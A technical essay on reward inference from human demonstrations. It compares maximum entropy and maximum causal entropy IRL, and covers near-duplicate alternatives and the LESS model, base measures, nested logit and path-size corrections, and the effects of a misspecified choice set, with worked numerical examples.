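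The 2008 approximation's optimism also makes it underweight rare disasters. Suppose a walker can take an inland path worth 3 or a cliff path worth 5 if they don't fall and −100 if they do. The chance of falling is 10 percent. The cliff path is worth −5.5 on average, and the causal model predicts that almost nobody takes it. Under the 2008 approximation, its value is log(0.9 × exp(5) + 0.1 × exp(−100)), or 4.9, and the model predicts that 87 percent of walkers take it. Making the fall worse changes practically nothing, because its exponential is already close to zero. A learner that uses this approximation and sees everyone walk inland therefore can't explain their choice by the danger of falling, however large a penalty it tries. It has to infer that walkers dislike the cliff path itself or especially like the inland one.

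Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and find the action probabilities that bring the resulting distribution over trajectories as close as possible to the 2008 one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gives the causal recursion, which averages over next states. The maximum causal entropy model is therefore the closest a person could come to a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories by choosing actions alone.

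Gleave and Toyer describe a second distortion. The ordinary entropy of a distribution over trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes, even when no outcome is better than any other. Suppose one action leads to a single state, another leads to either of two states, and all returns are equal. A softmax over the three trajectories, with no transition probabilities, gives the second action a probability of two thirds. The 2008 approximation avoids this particular error because it halves the weight of each of the two random trajectories.

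### When the difference can be ignored

The two recursions are identical when transitions are deterministic, as they are in the model of Pittsburgh's roads, so the approximation did not affect the taxi results.

When transitions are random, the 2008 recursion overvalues actions whose possible next states differ in value. If the differences are small, the excess is about β/2 times the variance of the next state's value. With β = 1, the recursion overvalues a road by only 0.005 if random delays make its value equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its average. If the value is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below, the excess is 0.43, and the recursion predicts that 61 percent of drivers will choose this road over a steady one with the same average. The excess does not change the predicted choices if it is the same for every action throughout the task, as it would be if the same random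 delay hit every route.

The error grows with β, whereas the disagreement over the unit of choice shrank. As the demonstrator becomes nearly optimal, the logarithm of the averaged exponentials approaches the value of the best possible outcome, however improbable that outcome is. At β = 0.1, both models predict that people take the gamble 38 percent of the time. At β = 10, the approximation predicts that they almost always gamble, while the causal model predicts that they almost never do.

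Some people like long shots, and the 2008 formula might fit them better than a model that averages outcomes. But it would represent this taste poorly, because β would set both how noisy their choices are and how much they like risk.

Discounting also counts as chance. Levine points out that a discount factor γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the task ends with no further reward. Under that reading, the leftover terms that prevented cancellation in discounted tasks are luck terms, which reflect the good luck of the task not having ended.

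### Which form do current papers use?

The name "maximum entropy" doesn't reliably show which form of entropy a method maximises. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole. Their method maximises causal entropy and rules out any use of future states. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the 2008 paper for its objective but also uses the causal form, the entropy of actions given states.

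The trajectory form is also still common. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a softmax over trajectories with one Z and no transition probabilities, which is correct for deterministic tasks. For random environments, Gammelli and colleagues' textbook still gives a distribution over whole trajectories that includes the dynamics. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2008 model with handling randomness in the environment because it covers a full distribution over trajectories. The model does define such a distribution, but the gamble shows that the distribution can be badly wrong.

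Both forms sometimes appear in the same paper. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes a demonstrator who maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the actions in each state, which is the causal model. But it writes the likelihood of a trajectory as transition probabilities times exp(return), divided by a single Z. These two models don't agree when transitions are random.

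Constraint inference learns rules about what a demonstrator may not do. When transitions are random, a demonstrator can't guarantee staying out of a forbidden state and can only avoid actions that are too likely to lead there. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) therefore uses maximum causal entropy and estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance along with the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents maximum causal entropy as an effective way to extend constraint inference to random environments. In this line of work, a constraint removes actions from the choice set, and it rules out a trajectory only by removing an action along it.

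## What happens when many alternatives are nearly the same?

When a constraint removes an option from the choice set of a Boltzmann model, the probability of every remaining option rises by the same factor. The odds between any two of them, a and b, stay as they were:

P(a | θ, C) / P(b | θ, C) = exp(β [r(a) − r(b)])

Both probabilities are divided by the same Z, so it cancels, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on what else is in C. In the drive-to-work example, the driver is 7.4 times as likely to take the flat 4 km road as the flat 6 km road, whether or not the hill road is open. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it, in which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The Boltzmann model is Luce's rule with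 exp(β r) as the desirability.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is convenient because, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* points out, a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the preferences among the rest. But it also means a copy of an option counts as a new option and takes probability from all the others.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. According to *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), his own example was a choice among a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony and the same symphony with a different conductor, but the objection became famous through an example about buses. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit*, give a car and a bus the same travel time and assume that only travel time matters. A Boltzmann model then predicts that half of commuters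 drive. If the bus company paints some buses red and the learner lists red and blue buses separately, the predicted share of drivers falls to a third, although travel times are unchanged.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a numerical example of a similar case. A traveller who doesn't care about colour takes the bus 60 percent of the time when the alternative is a train. When there are buses in three colours, the traveller takes each kind of bus 20 percent of the time and the train 40 percent. A learner that fits a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to the choices between one bus and the train infers that the bus is better by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If it fits the model to the choices among all four, it infers that each bus is worse than the train by ln 2, or about 0.69.

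If an option with reward r appears n times, the copies together add n exp(β r) to Z, the same amount as a single option with reward r + ln(n)/β. Ten copies therefore have the same effect on Z as raising the reward of a single copy by 2.3 at β = 1, or by 0.23 at β = 10.

Near-duplicates have the same effect in text. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If "dog" and "cat" each have a probability of 1/2, adding "feline" lowers "dog" to 1/3. In a larger example from *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one response and a single response with a different meaning, all equally good. The paraphrases together get 91 percent of the probability.

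The derivation of the softmax from unobserved shocks assumes that the shocks are independent, but a traffic jam delays red and blue buses alike.

### Near-copies in a space of trajectories

Near-copies of a trajectory arise naturally. A person who carries a cup across a room could have held it a millimetre higher or walked slightly more slowly past the door. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) points out that trajectory spaces are continuous and bounded, so they contain trajectories with every degree of similarity, and that some regions are more crowded than others. A motion through open space has many more close neighbours than one that squeezes between two obstacles or takes a robot arm near its joint limits.

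Suppose a learner describes each trajectory by ten waypoints. In open space, each waypoint could be in any of five positions without making a noticeable difference, which gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, versions of the same motion. In a narrow gap, each waypoint has only two possible positions, which gives 1,024 versions. If all these trajectories have the same return and β = 1, the trajectory-level model predicts that people choose open space about 9,500 times as often as the gap, as if going through the gap lowered the return by 9.2. With twenty waypoints, this apparent penalty doubles to 18.3, although the person and the room are the same.

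The effect of near-duplicate options on an inferred reward depends on whether they resemble the chosen option or a rejected one. In the example of the drive to work, one trip along the flat 4 km road raised the posterior on "dislikes hills" from 0.50 to 0.75. If the hill road is replaced by ten parallel 3 km streets over the same hill, and the learner lists them separately, the same trip raises the posterior to 0.92. If there are instead ten equivalent versions of the flat road, a trip on one of them raises it only to 0.56.

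Bobu and colleagues call these effects over-learning and under-learning. A Boltzmann learner draws a strong conclusion from a demonstration in a sparse region and a weak one from a demonstration in a dense region. In the example, copies of the flat road add the same amount to Z under both hypotheses, which reduces the relative effect of the hill road, where the hypotheses disagree. Copies of the hill road increase that effect. These results are mistakes if the driver first decides whether to go over the hill or round it and then takes whichever street comes first, but not if the driver chooses among all the streets as separate options.

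### The LESS model

Bobu and colleagues built an alternative called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections). They started from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it:

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] × [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable attribute x is, and the intensity s(x, o), usually 0 or 1, records whether o has it. The sum in the first bracket covers all attributes on offer, and the sum in the second covers all options. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, the traveller chooses a bus with probability 3/5 and then each colour with probability 1/3, so each bus has probability 0.2. When no two options share an attribute, the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

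To apply the rule to trajectories, Bobu and colleagues treat the whole list of feature totals φ(c) as the single attribute of trajectory c, with exp(r(c)) as its value. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability of one option, which is reasonable because the reward depends only on the features. But when features are continuous, two trajectories rarely match exactly, so this step alone changes almost nothing.

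They therefore replace the yes-or-no intensity with a degree of similarity, which is highest for identical features and falls off with distance. Apart from a constant factor, it is

s(c, c′) = exp(−‖φ(c) − φ(c′)‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. Adding up the similarity of c to every trajectory in the choice set measures how crowded its neighbourhood is. Call this density D(c). The probability of a trajectory is then

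P(c | θ, C) ∝ exp(r(c)) / D(c)

Suppose one trajectory passes to the left of an obstacle and three almost identical ones pass to the right, and all four are equally good. The left trajectory has density 1 and each right one has density 3. Dividing by density gives the left trajectory weight 1 and each right one weight 1/3, so the left trajectory gets half the probability. In the driving example, dividing by density brings the posterior back to 0.75 in both crowded cases, if the bandwidth is small enough to keep the three kinds of road separate.

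LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model when the bandwidth σ is very small, because each trajectory then resembles only itself, or very large, because all trajectories then resemble each other equally. In both cases every density is the same and cancels, although exact duplicates still share their probability when σ is small. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes a sample of trajectories most likely under the estimated density. As printed, their criterion includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which is proportional to 1/σ and so grows without limit as σ shrinks. Anyone who implements it has to leave that term out, or σ will go to zero.

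### Do people choose this way?

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online with 80 people, excluding 3 who failed an attention check. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a trajectory. One group chose between two trajectories of equal length, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5 percent went left. Another group had two more trajectories of the same length on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left drops to 23 percent, because the odds of going left change from 0.90 to 1 into 0.90 to 3. LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5 percent. The observed share was 41 percent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

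This evidence is modest. In the second group, 41 percent was 15 of 37 people, and the margin of error spans about 25 to 57 percent. The predictions also rely on the first group's 47.5 percent being exact, though it comes from 40 people. Participants favoured one of the three right-hand trajectories over the other two, which neither model predicted. They also picked from a menu on a screen, whereas a person giving a demonstration has to come up with a trajectory.

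The prediction of 47.5 percent also depends on densities that Bobu and colleagues set by hand: one for the left trajectory and three for each right trajectory. All four trajectories have the same length, so if length were the only feature, they would have the same density and LESS would predict 23 percent, as the Boltzmann model does. The result supports LESS only if we also assume that people group trajectories by side.

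To test reward inference, Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators in a grid with two objects, who preferred to stay either close to or far from each one. They drew demonstrations from either the Boltzmann model or LESS, then inferred the reward with each model. Eight true rewards with 150 random draws each gave 1,200 sets of demonstrations per type of demonstrator. The learner put more probability on the true reward when its model matched the demonstrator's, whether that was Boltzmann or LESS. So any advantage of LESS depends on people actually behaving as it predicts.

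One set of simulated demonstrations shows how sparse regions can dominate a Boltzmann learner's inference. Most trajectories avoided both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two passed close to the lower object, where trajectories were denser. The LESS learner divided its belief between "avoid both objects" and "avoid only the upper one". The Boltzmann learner practically ignored the two trajectories and correctly inferred that the demonstrator wanted to avoid both. Bobu and colleagues note that it could have been just as confidently wrong if the misleading trajectories had been in the sparse region.

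### The robot arm

The last experiment used real demonstrations, in which twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand to carry a coffee mug to a goal. They kept the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in a third. It is impossible to sum over every motion of such an arm, so Bobu and colleagues summed over random samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories, though sampling has its own problems. They drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the ten resulting posteriors differed.

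With a single demonstration of the laptop task, the LESS posteriors were more consistent than the Boltzmann posteriors at sample sizes of 10, 30 and 100, but the two did not differ significantly at 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the task of avoiding one's own body, the methods differed significantly only at 1,000, possibly because those demonstrations were more ambiguous. The general pattern makes sense because each new sample changes how crowded the area around the demonstration is, which changes the Boltzmann learner's confidence, whereas LESS divides out the effect of crowding.

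Bobu and colleagues then pooled the 12 demonstrations of each task to infer what the average person wanted. The result reversed, and the LESS posteriors varied more than the Boltzmann ones, although both methods became more consistent as the samples grew. The researchers explain that among 12 demonstrations, a few are likely to fall in a sparse region whichever sample the learner draws. Those few dominate the Boltzmann inference, so it keeps giving the same answer.

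However, a method can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a learner that ignored the demonstrations would give the same posterior for every sample. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment can't show which method came closer to them. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations.

### A continuous choice set needs a base measure

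If the choice set is a list, a Boltzmann model with zero reward gives every entry the same probability. If the choice set is a continuum, the partition function is an integral, and "the same probability for every option" could mean several things.

A person who doesn't care how long a 1 km walk takes can finish it in anywhere from 5 to 20 minutes. If all durations have equal weight, the probability of finishing within 10 minutes is 1/3, because 5 of the 15 available minutes qualify. But the same walks have speeds from 3 to 12 km/h, and finishing within 10 minutes means walking at 6 km/h or more. If all speeds have equal weight, the probability is 2/3, because 6 of the 9 available km/h qualify. If equal ratios have equal weight, so that going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20, the probability is 1/2. All three probabilities come from Boltzmann models with the same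 choice set, β and reward of zero.

What differs is the base measure m(c), which multiplies the exponential:

p(c | θ, C) = m(c) exp(β r(c)) / Z, with Z = ∫ m(c) exp(β r(c)) dc

Weighting speeds equally gives a walk of duration t a weight proportional to 1/t² per minute, so a 5-minute walk has 16 times the weight of a 20-minute one. At β = 1, this is the same as weighting durations equally and adding a reward of −2 ln t. A learner can therefore mistake a base measure for a preference. If people choose speeds at random and the learner weights durations equally, it will observe an average walk of 9.2 minutes instead of the 12.5 it expects, and infer that each extra minute lowers the walker's reward by about 0.2. Over the full 15-minute range, this adds up to a penalty of 3 units, as large as the driver's penalty for the hill, even though the walker was in no hurry.

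Replacing the continuum with a list still requires choosing how to weight the alternatives. A list of walks in one-minute steps weights durations equally, while a list in 1 km/h steps weights speeds equally. For continuous actions, IIA concerns the ratio of two densities relative to a reference measure, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* calls the choice of measure "an additional modeling input". Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gives equal weight to equal volumes in the coordinates its designers used to describe the actions.

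Near-copies raise the same problem as the choice of base measure, since a region with more copies gets more weight. LESS still uses a base measure, but an implicit one. It divides by the density of trajectories, which cancels the effect of crowding and leaves approximately equal weight per unit of the feature. A LESS learner would put the chance of finishing the walk within 10 minutes at about 1/3 if the feature is duration and about 2/3 if it is speed.

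### Nests and overlapping routes

Economists have a simpler remedy for copies, the nested logit model. The modeller sorts the options into groups, called nests. The person picks a nest and then an option inside it:

P(c | nest k) ∝ exp(β_k r(c))

P(nest k) ∝ exp(μ V_k), where V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k r(c)), summed over the options c in nest k

V_k is the soft value of the nest. If μ equals β_k for every nest, the formulas reduce to the ordinary Boltzmann model. If μ is smaller than β_k, options in the same nest mainly take probability from each other. The ten paraphrases in the example together get 91 percent of the probability when μ/β_k is 1, 76 percent when it is 0.5, and close to 50 percent as it approaches zero. IIA still holds inside each nest.

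Nests work badly when an option resembles two others that don't resemble each other. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines serving two destinations. Airline r flies to both, s only to the first and t only to the second. A traveller who likes the destinations equally and is indifferent between airlines picks r with probability 3/4 when the only other option is s or t, and 1/2 when all three are available. A Luce rule that fits the two-airline choices would predict 3/5 for all three. The cross-nested logit model lets nests overlap, but Gul and colleagues object that its parameters can't be read as fixed values of attributes, because they change when the set of options does. The values in the attribute rule stay the same when options are added or removed.

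Routes overlap in just this way, since a route can share its first half with one alternative and its second half with another. Researchers who model route choice often use a path-size correction, which lowers the weight of a route according to how much of it other routes share:

PS(c) = Σ (length of segment / length of c) × (1 / number of routes in C using the segment)

The path size PS(c) is a sum over the segments of route c, and the model adds ln PS(c) to the route's return. A route that shares no segments with the others has a path size of 1, so its return doesn't change. Two identical routes have a path size of 1/2 each, so together they count as one route.

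In the earlier example of three equally good routes from A to B, routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A. If every route is 4 km long and the shared road is 3 km, routes 1 and 2 each have a path size of 0.625. The path-size model then gives route 3 a probability of 44 percent, between the trajectory-level model's 33 percent and the action-level model's 50 percent. This probability rises towards 50 percent as the shared road gets longer and falls towards 33 percent as it gets shorter, so a single extra side street no longer causes the jump seen in the trajectory-level model.

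The path-size correction and LESS can differ on which routes count as copies. Path size measures shared road, so it treats two routes on opposite sides of town as distinct even if they are alike in every feature. LESS with features such as length and number of turns would treat them as near-copies. Path size also depends on which routes the learner lists, so it requires the kind of list that recursive models were designed to avoid.

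Overlap can also arise over time, when a person can reach the same outcome now or later. Suppose a person values s and t equally and has three rounds in which to take one of them or postpone the decision. Under the sequential version of Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, the person ends up with s half the time. Removing s from the last round raises this to 54 percent, because postponing is less attractive without a last chance to take s. Gul and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on such sequences, so it is unclear how closely people follow the rule.

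### When is the plain Boltzmann model right?

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* proves that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), together with the usual axioms for decisions under risk and the condition that better options be more likely, leads to the softmax and to soft values. The paper therefore advises using the Boltzmann model, as the only consistent choice, when the options are genuinely distinct, but not when many of them are variants of one another. It suggests checking whether the log odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed. Bobu and colleagues' online study in effect ran this test on people. When they added two trajectories on the right, the odds of the left trajectory against an average right-hand one rose from 0.9 to about 2.

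The proof is about how an agent should choose, not how people actually choose. It applies the axiom in each state separately, and the paper leaves open whether IIA among actions implies IIA among trajectories. The three-route example shows that the answer depends on which values the softmax uses. A softmax over ordinary Q-values satisfies IIA at every junction, but opening route 2 changes the odds of route 1 against route 3 from 1 to 1/2. With soft values, known next states and no discounting, the odds between two trajectories depend only on their returns.

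All these remedies rely on a measure of similarity, which is itself an assumption. Gul and colleagues argue that duplicates and attributes are properties of the person choosing, not of the objects. A red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates for someone who cares about colour. To decide which trajectories count as similar, a learner must therefore already know something about what the person cares about, which is what it was trying to find out.

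Bobu and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of mistake in simulation. Their simulated demonstrators also judged similarity by a trajectory's average horizontal and vertical position, which the learner didn't know about. LESS still inferred the reward more accurately than the Boltzmann model. But they warn that if a hidden feature makes every option distinct to the person, the person behaves almost like a Boltzmann chooser, and the Boltzmann learner may do better. They suggest that the learner could compare trajectories directly instead of features, but it would then need a measure of distance between trajectories, which depends on the units and on how densely the learner samples the trajectories in time.

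In principle, the person's own grouping can be recovered from behaviour. Gul and colleagues prove that choice frequencies determine the attributes and their values when the choices come from a rich enough variety of sets, including many options with only one attribute. A handful of demonstrations from one enormous, unlisted set does not come close to meeting this condition.

Still, this reply doesn't favour the plain Boltzmann model, which also assumes a measure of similarity. It treats any two distinct trajectories as completely dissimilar, however small the difference, and weights them equally in whatever coordinates the programmer happened to use. A learner can at least check whether the choice of measure matters by repeating the inference with different bandwidths or base measures. In the driving example, every way of counting the streets favoured "dislikes hills", but the posterior ranged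 from 0.56 to 0.92.

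## What goes wrong when the assumed alternatives are not the real ones?

A learner that weights every option sensibly can still include options the person wasn't choosing between. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper buying peanuts in a shop that sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap pack with dull packaging and more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

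The error comes from the partition function, Z. With one pack in the actual choice set, Z has one term, so the purchase has probability 1 under every reward and the learner should conclude nothing from it. The assumed set adds a term for the cheap pack. That term is large under rewards that favour cheap peanuts, so those rewards, including the true one, lose probability.

Freedman and colleagues call this mismatch choice set misspecification. The person chooses from the actual choice set, while the learner updates its beliefs using the assumed one. The assumed set can be too large because the person lacks a skill the learner assumes they have, or because something hides options from them, as the packaging did. It can be too small if the person can do more than the learner expects.

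### Five kinds of mismatch

If the person does something outside the assumed set, the learner can detect the mismatch because it considered that action impossible, and Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on a safe default policy. They study mismatches that the learner can't detect this way, in which both the real and assumed sets contain the demonstration.

Freedman and colleagues label each kind with a letter and a number. The letter is A if both sets contain the best option, the one with the highest true reward in either set, and B if only the assumed set does. The number is 1 if the assumed set is a proper subset of the actual one, 2 if it is a proper superset, and 3 if the sets overlap but each has options the other lacks. There is no class B1, because a subset of the actual set can't contain an option that the actual set lacks. The peanut example belongs to B2,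 because the assumed set contains everything the shopper noticed plus a better pack.

One analysis of mismatched choice sets leaves out cases in which only the actual set contains the best option, because the person would pick that option and reveal the mismatch. This holds for someone who always picks the best option, but a noisy person might pick an option that is in both sets, and the learner would get no warning.

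### The lava grids

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four 20-by-20 grids. A trajectory starts in the upper-left corner, moves one square at a time in any of eight directions, and ends at a goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps. Each square contains between 0 and 1 unit of lava. The return is a weighted sum of the lava crossed, the number of steps and whether the trajectory reaches the goal. The learner knows that the goal's weight is 2 and has a uniform prior over the other two weights.

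For each grid, the researchers collected every trajectory that is optimal under at least one candidate reward, then drew both sets at random from these trajectories. They drew six pairs of sets per grid, which gave 24 cases for each class. A simulated person picked the trajectory with the highest true return in the actual set, without noise. The learner then applied Bayes' rule once with each set and planned the best route for the average weights of each posterior.

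Regret is the true return of the route planned with the actual set, minus that of the route planned with the assumed set. It can be negative because it compares the learner with one that has the actual set, not with one that knows the true reward. The researchers also calculated the entropy of the posterior based on the actual set, minus that of the posterior based on the assumed set. A positive difference means the assumed set made the learner overconfident.

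| Class | Assumed set compared with actual set | Which sets contain the best option | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | smaller | both | overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | larger | both | underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | partly overlapping | both | overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | larger | assumed only | underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | partly overlapping | assumed only | no clear tendency | 2.059 |

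The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set usually didn't change the learner's beliefs enough to make its route worse. The mean regret in B3 was nine times that in B2 and slightly more than the value of reaching the goal. But that mean depends on a few very large losses. The worst, a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it, and its standard error is about 1.3. Twenty-four cases are too few to establish the average regret in B3, but they show that B3 can cause much larger losses than B2 or A3, where the worst regrets were 1.6 and 1.2.

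Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn choice sets aren't realistic. In a fifth grid they tried a bias that people might plausibly have, in which the simulated person considers only trajectories that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests stopping there. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and also considers a trajectory that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person doesn't consider that trajectory and demonstrates a long route that crosses lava. The learner's inference was wrong and underconfident, with a regret of 0.666. The two sets differed by a single trajectory, which is a B2 mismatch, and the regret was nearly three times the B2 average.

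### How a demonstration can teach the opposite

Suppose the shop also sells a tiny pack in even flashier packaging, at an even higher price. The cheap, flashy and tiny packs have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a shopper who wants value, and 0, 1 and 2 for a shopper who wants attractive packaging. The learner considers both hypotheses equally likely, and β = 1. The shopper actually wants value but notices only the flashy and tiny packs, and buys the flashy one.

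| Assumed choice set | Kind of mismatch | Probability of "wants value" after one purchase | After five purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| flashy, tiny | none | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| cheap, flashy, tiny | B2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| flashy | A1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheap, flashy | B3 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The gradient derived earlier explains the pattern. When learning starts from zero weights, the first update is proportional to the demonstration's features minus their unweighted average over the assumed set. The flashy pack is better value than the average of flashy and tiny, so with that set the learner treats the purchase as evidence that the buyer wants value. It is worse value than the average of cheap and flashy, so with that set the same purchase is evidence against wanting value. Repeating the purchase makes the learner more certain of whichever conclusion it reached.

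In the B3 row, the learner wrongly adds a better pack that the shopper overlooked and leaves out the worse pack that the shopper rejected. In a similar example from Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person has two poor routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. When the learner assumes the person could choose from both of these plus shorter routes with the same amount of lava, it infers correctly that the person dislikes lava, but also that they like long routes. When it replaces the rejected route with routes that are shorter and less exposed to lava, it infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

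They argue that the learner updates directly away from the truth when the demonstration is the worst option in the assumed set, and that this can happen only in B3. In the A classes the demonstration is the best option, and in B2 the assumed set includes whatever the person rejected, so it contains something worse than the demonstration. But the B2 argument requires the person to have had at least two options, as they note, and in their peanut example the shopper noticed only one. If the learner assumes the choice was between the cheap and flashy packs, the flashy one is the worst for a value-seeker, and the posterior on "wants value" drops to 0.27 even though the mismatch is B2. A forum post, *Introduction to Choice set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, dismisses the case of a single option as impractical, but people who grab the first thing they see are in this position.

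Getting one option in the choice set wrong can cause a large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asks whether a slight error in the model of behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong et al. (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is less reassuring for choice sets, because a nearly correct set can still give a very inaccurate model. For example, a value-seeker who notices only the flashy pack buys it with probability 1, but a learner that assumes she also noticed the cheap pack puts that probability at 0.27.

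### When do the errors cancel?

Freedman and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong choice set causes zero regret on average if two conditions hold. The first is symmetry, meaning that each pair of actual and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair with the two swapped. The second is that the person would give the same demonstration from either set.

To see why, let R(C, c) be the true return a robot gets if it infers the reward from demonstration c with assumed set C and then plans accordingly. If the actual set is X and the assumed set is Y, then

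regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If we exchange the sets, the person still demonstrates c, by the second condition, so the regret becomes R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. Both situations are equally likely, by the first condition, so the regrets cancel on average. The same argument works for any other quantity that changes sign when the sets are exchanged, including the difference in entropy.

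The second condition holds in the A classes because both sets contain the best option and the simulated person always picks it. Exchanging the sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case, and an A3 case into another A3 case, which is consistent with A3's mean regret of almost zero. The reported figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, including the quartiles, so the two rows of the table probably report one experiment, with the same cases and the sets exchanged.

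The condition fails in the B classes. A shopper who saw both packs of peanuts would buy the cheaper one, so swapping the choice sets changes the demonstration. It also fails for people who choose noisily, because their choices vary with the set even when every set contains the best option.

Symmetry is just as doubtful in practice. Designers of learning algorithms usually assume, as in Jeon and colleagues' account of demonstrations, that people could have demonstrated any trajectory. This assumption can overestimate the actual set but not underestimate it, so the theorem doesn't show that a designer who uses it can expect the errors to average out.

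### Does a small set make the learner overconfident?

Intuitively, each rejected option is evidence. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) describe someone choosing a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. The more boxes she passes up, the more likely it is that she really likes eggplant. People do seem to reason like this. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp had students rank 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested a liking for a certain candy. Counting up from the weakest, choosing that candy over one other candy ranked 34th, and choosing it over two, three and four other single candies ranked 38th, 40th and 42nd.

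Freedman and colleagues found that in A1, where the assumed set is too small, the learner was overconfident by 0.256 on average, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. If rejected options are evidence, a learner that leaves some out should instead be underconfident. Their paper doesn't explain the result or report the value of β. The guess in the forum post is that the learner becomes more confident because it knows of fewer alternatives. That can't be the whole reason, because removing alternatives makes the demonstration more probable under every candidate reward, and confidence depends on whether its probability rises by a larger factor under some rewards than under others.

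A very small assumed set can't cause overconfidence. If the demonstration is its only option, the posterior equals the prior, and a uniform prior has the highest entropy possible. With a moderately small set, the effect depends on which options are missing. In the drive to work, the hill road supplied the evidence about hills, and equivalent versions of the flat road diluted it. A learner is therefore overconfident if it lists one flat road when the driver considered ten, and underconfident if it leaves out the hill road.

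The students also gave little weight to rejected options that supplied no evidence. When a person chose one of four bags that all contained the target candy, that choice ranked 7th from the bottom, even though the person had turned down three bags.

Dilution requires noise. At β = 10, the trip along the flat road raises the probability of "dislikes hills" above 0.999 whether there is one flat road or ten. Freedman and colleagues' result could therefore be explained by a low β and missing options that mostly diluted the evidence. A subtraction in the wrong order could also explain it. Without noise, a too-small set could only make the learner less confident, and a too-large one only more confident, but all three classes in which one set contains the other (A1, A2 and B2) came out the opposite way. The paper doesn't contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

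### Building the alternatives from the demonstration

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study people who can't demonstrate what they want. In their example, someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright but has to steer its many joints with a joystick, and the best they can do still spills three quarters of the coffee.

Suppose a learner with β = 5 considers two rewards equally likely, the fraction of coffee kept and the fraction spilled, and sees one demonstration that spills three quarters of the coffee. If the learner assumes the alternatives ranged evenly from spilling nothing to spilling everything, Z is the same under both rewards, and the learner assigns a probability of 0.92 to "wants to spill". If it assumes the only alternative was spilling everything, it assigns 0.78 to "wants to keep the coffee".

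Jonnavittula and Losey analyse the limit of very large β, assuming that the person always gives their best available demonstration and that the learner's set includes it. Each candidate reward then either makes the demonstration the best option in the assumed set or is impossible. Every additional option is another test for a reward to fail, so a larger set leaves the same rewards or fewer. They call a learner risk-seeking if its posterior has less entropy than it would have with the actual set, and risk-averse if it has more. Overestimating the person's options makes the learner risk-seeking, and underestimating them makes it risk-averse. (Going from fewer rewards to lower entropy is safe if the prior is uniform. With a lopsided prior, ruling out the favourite can leave the learner less certain.)

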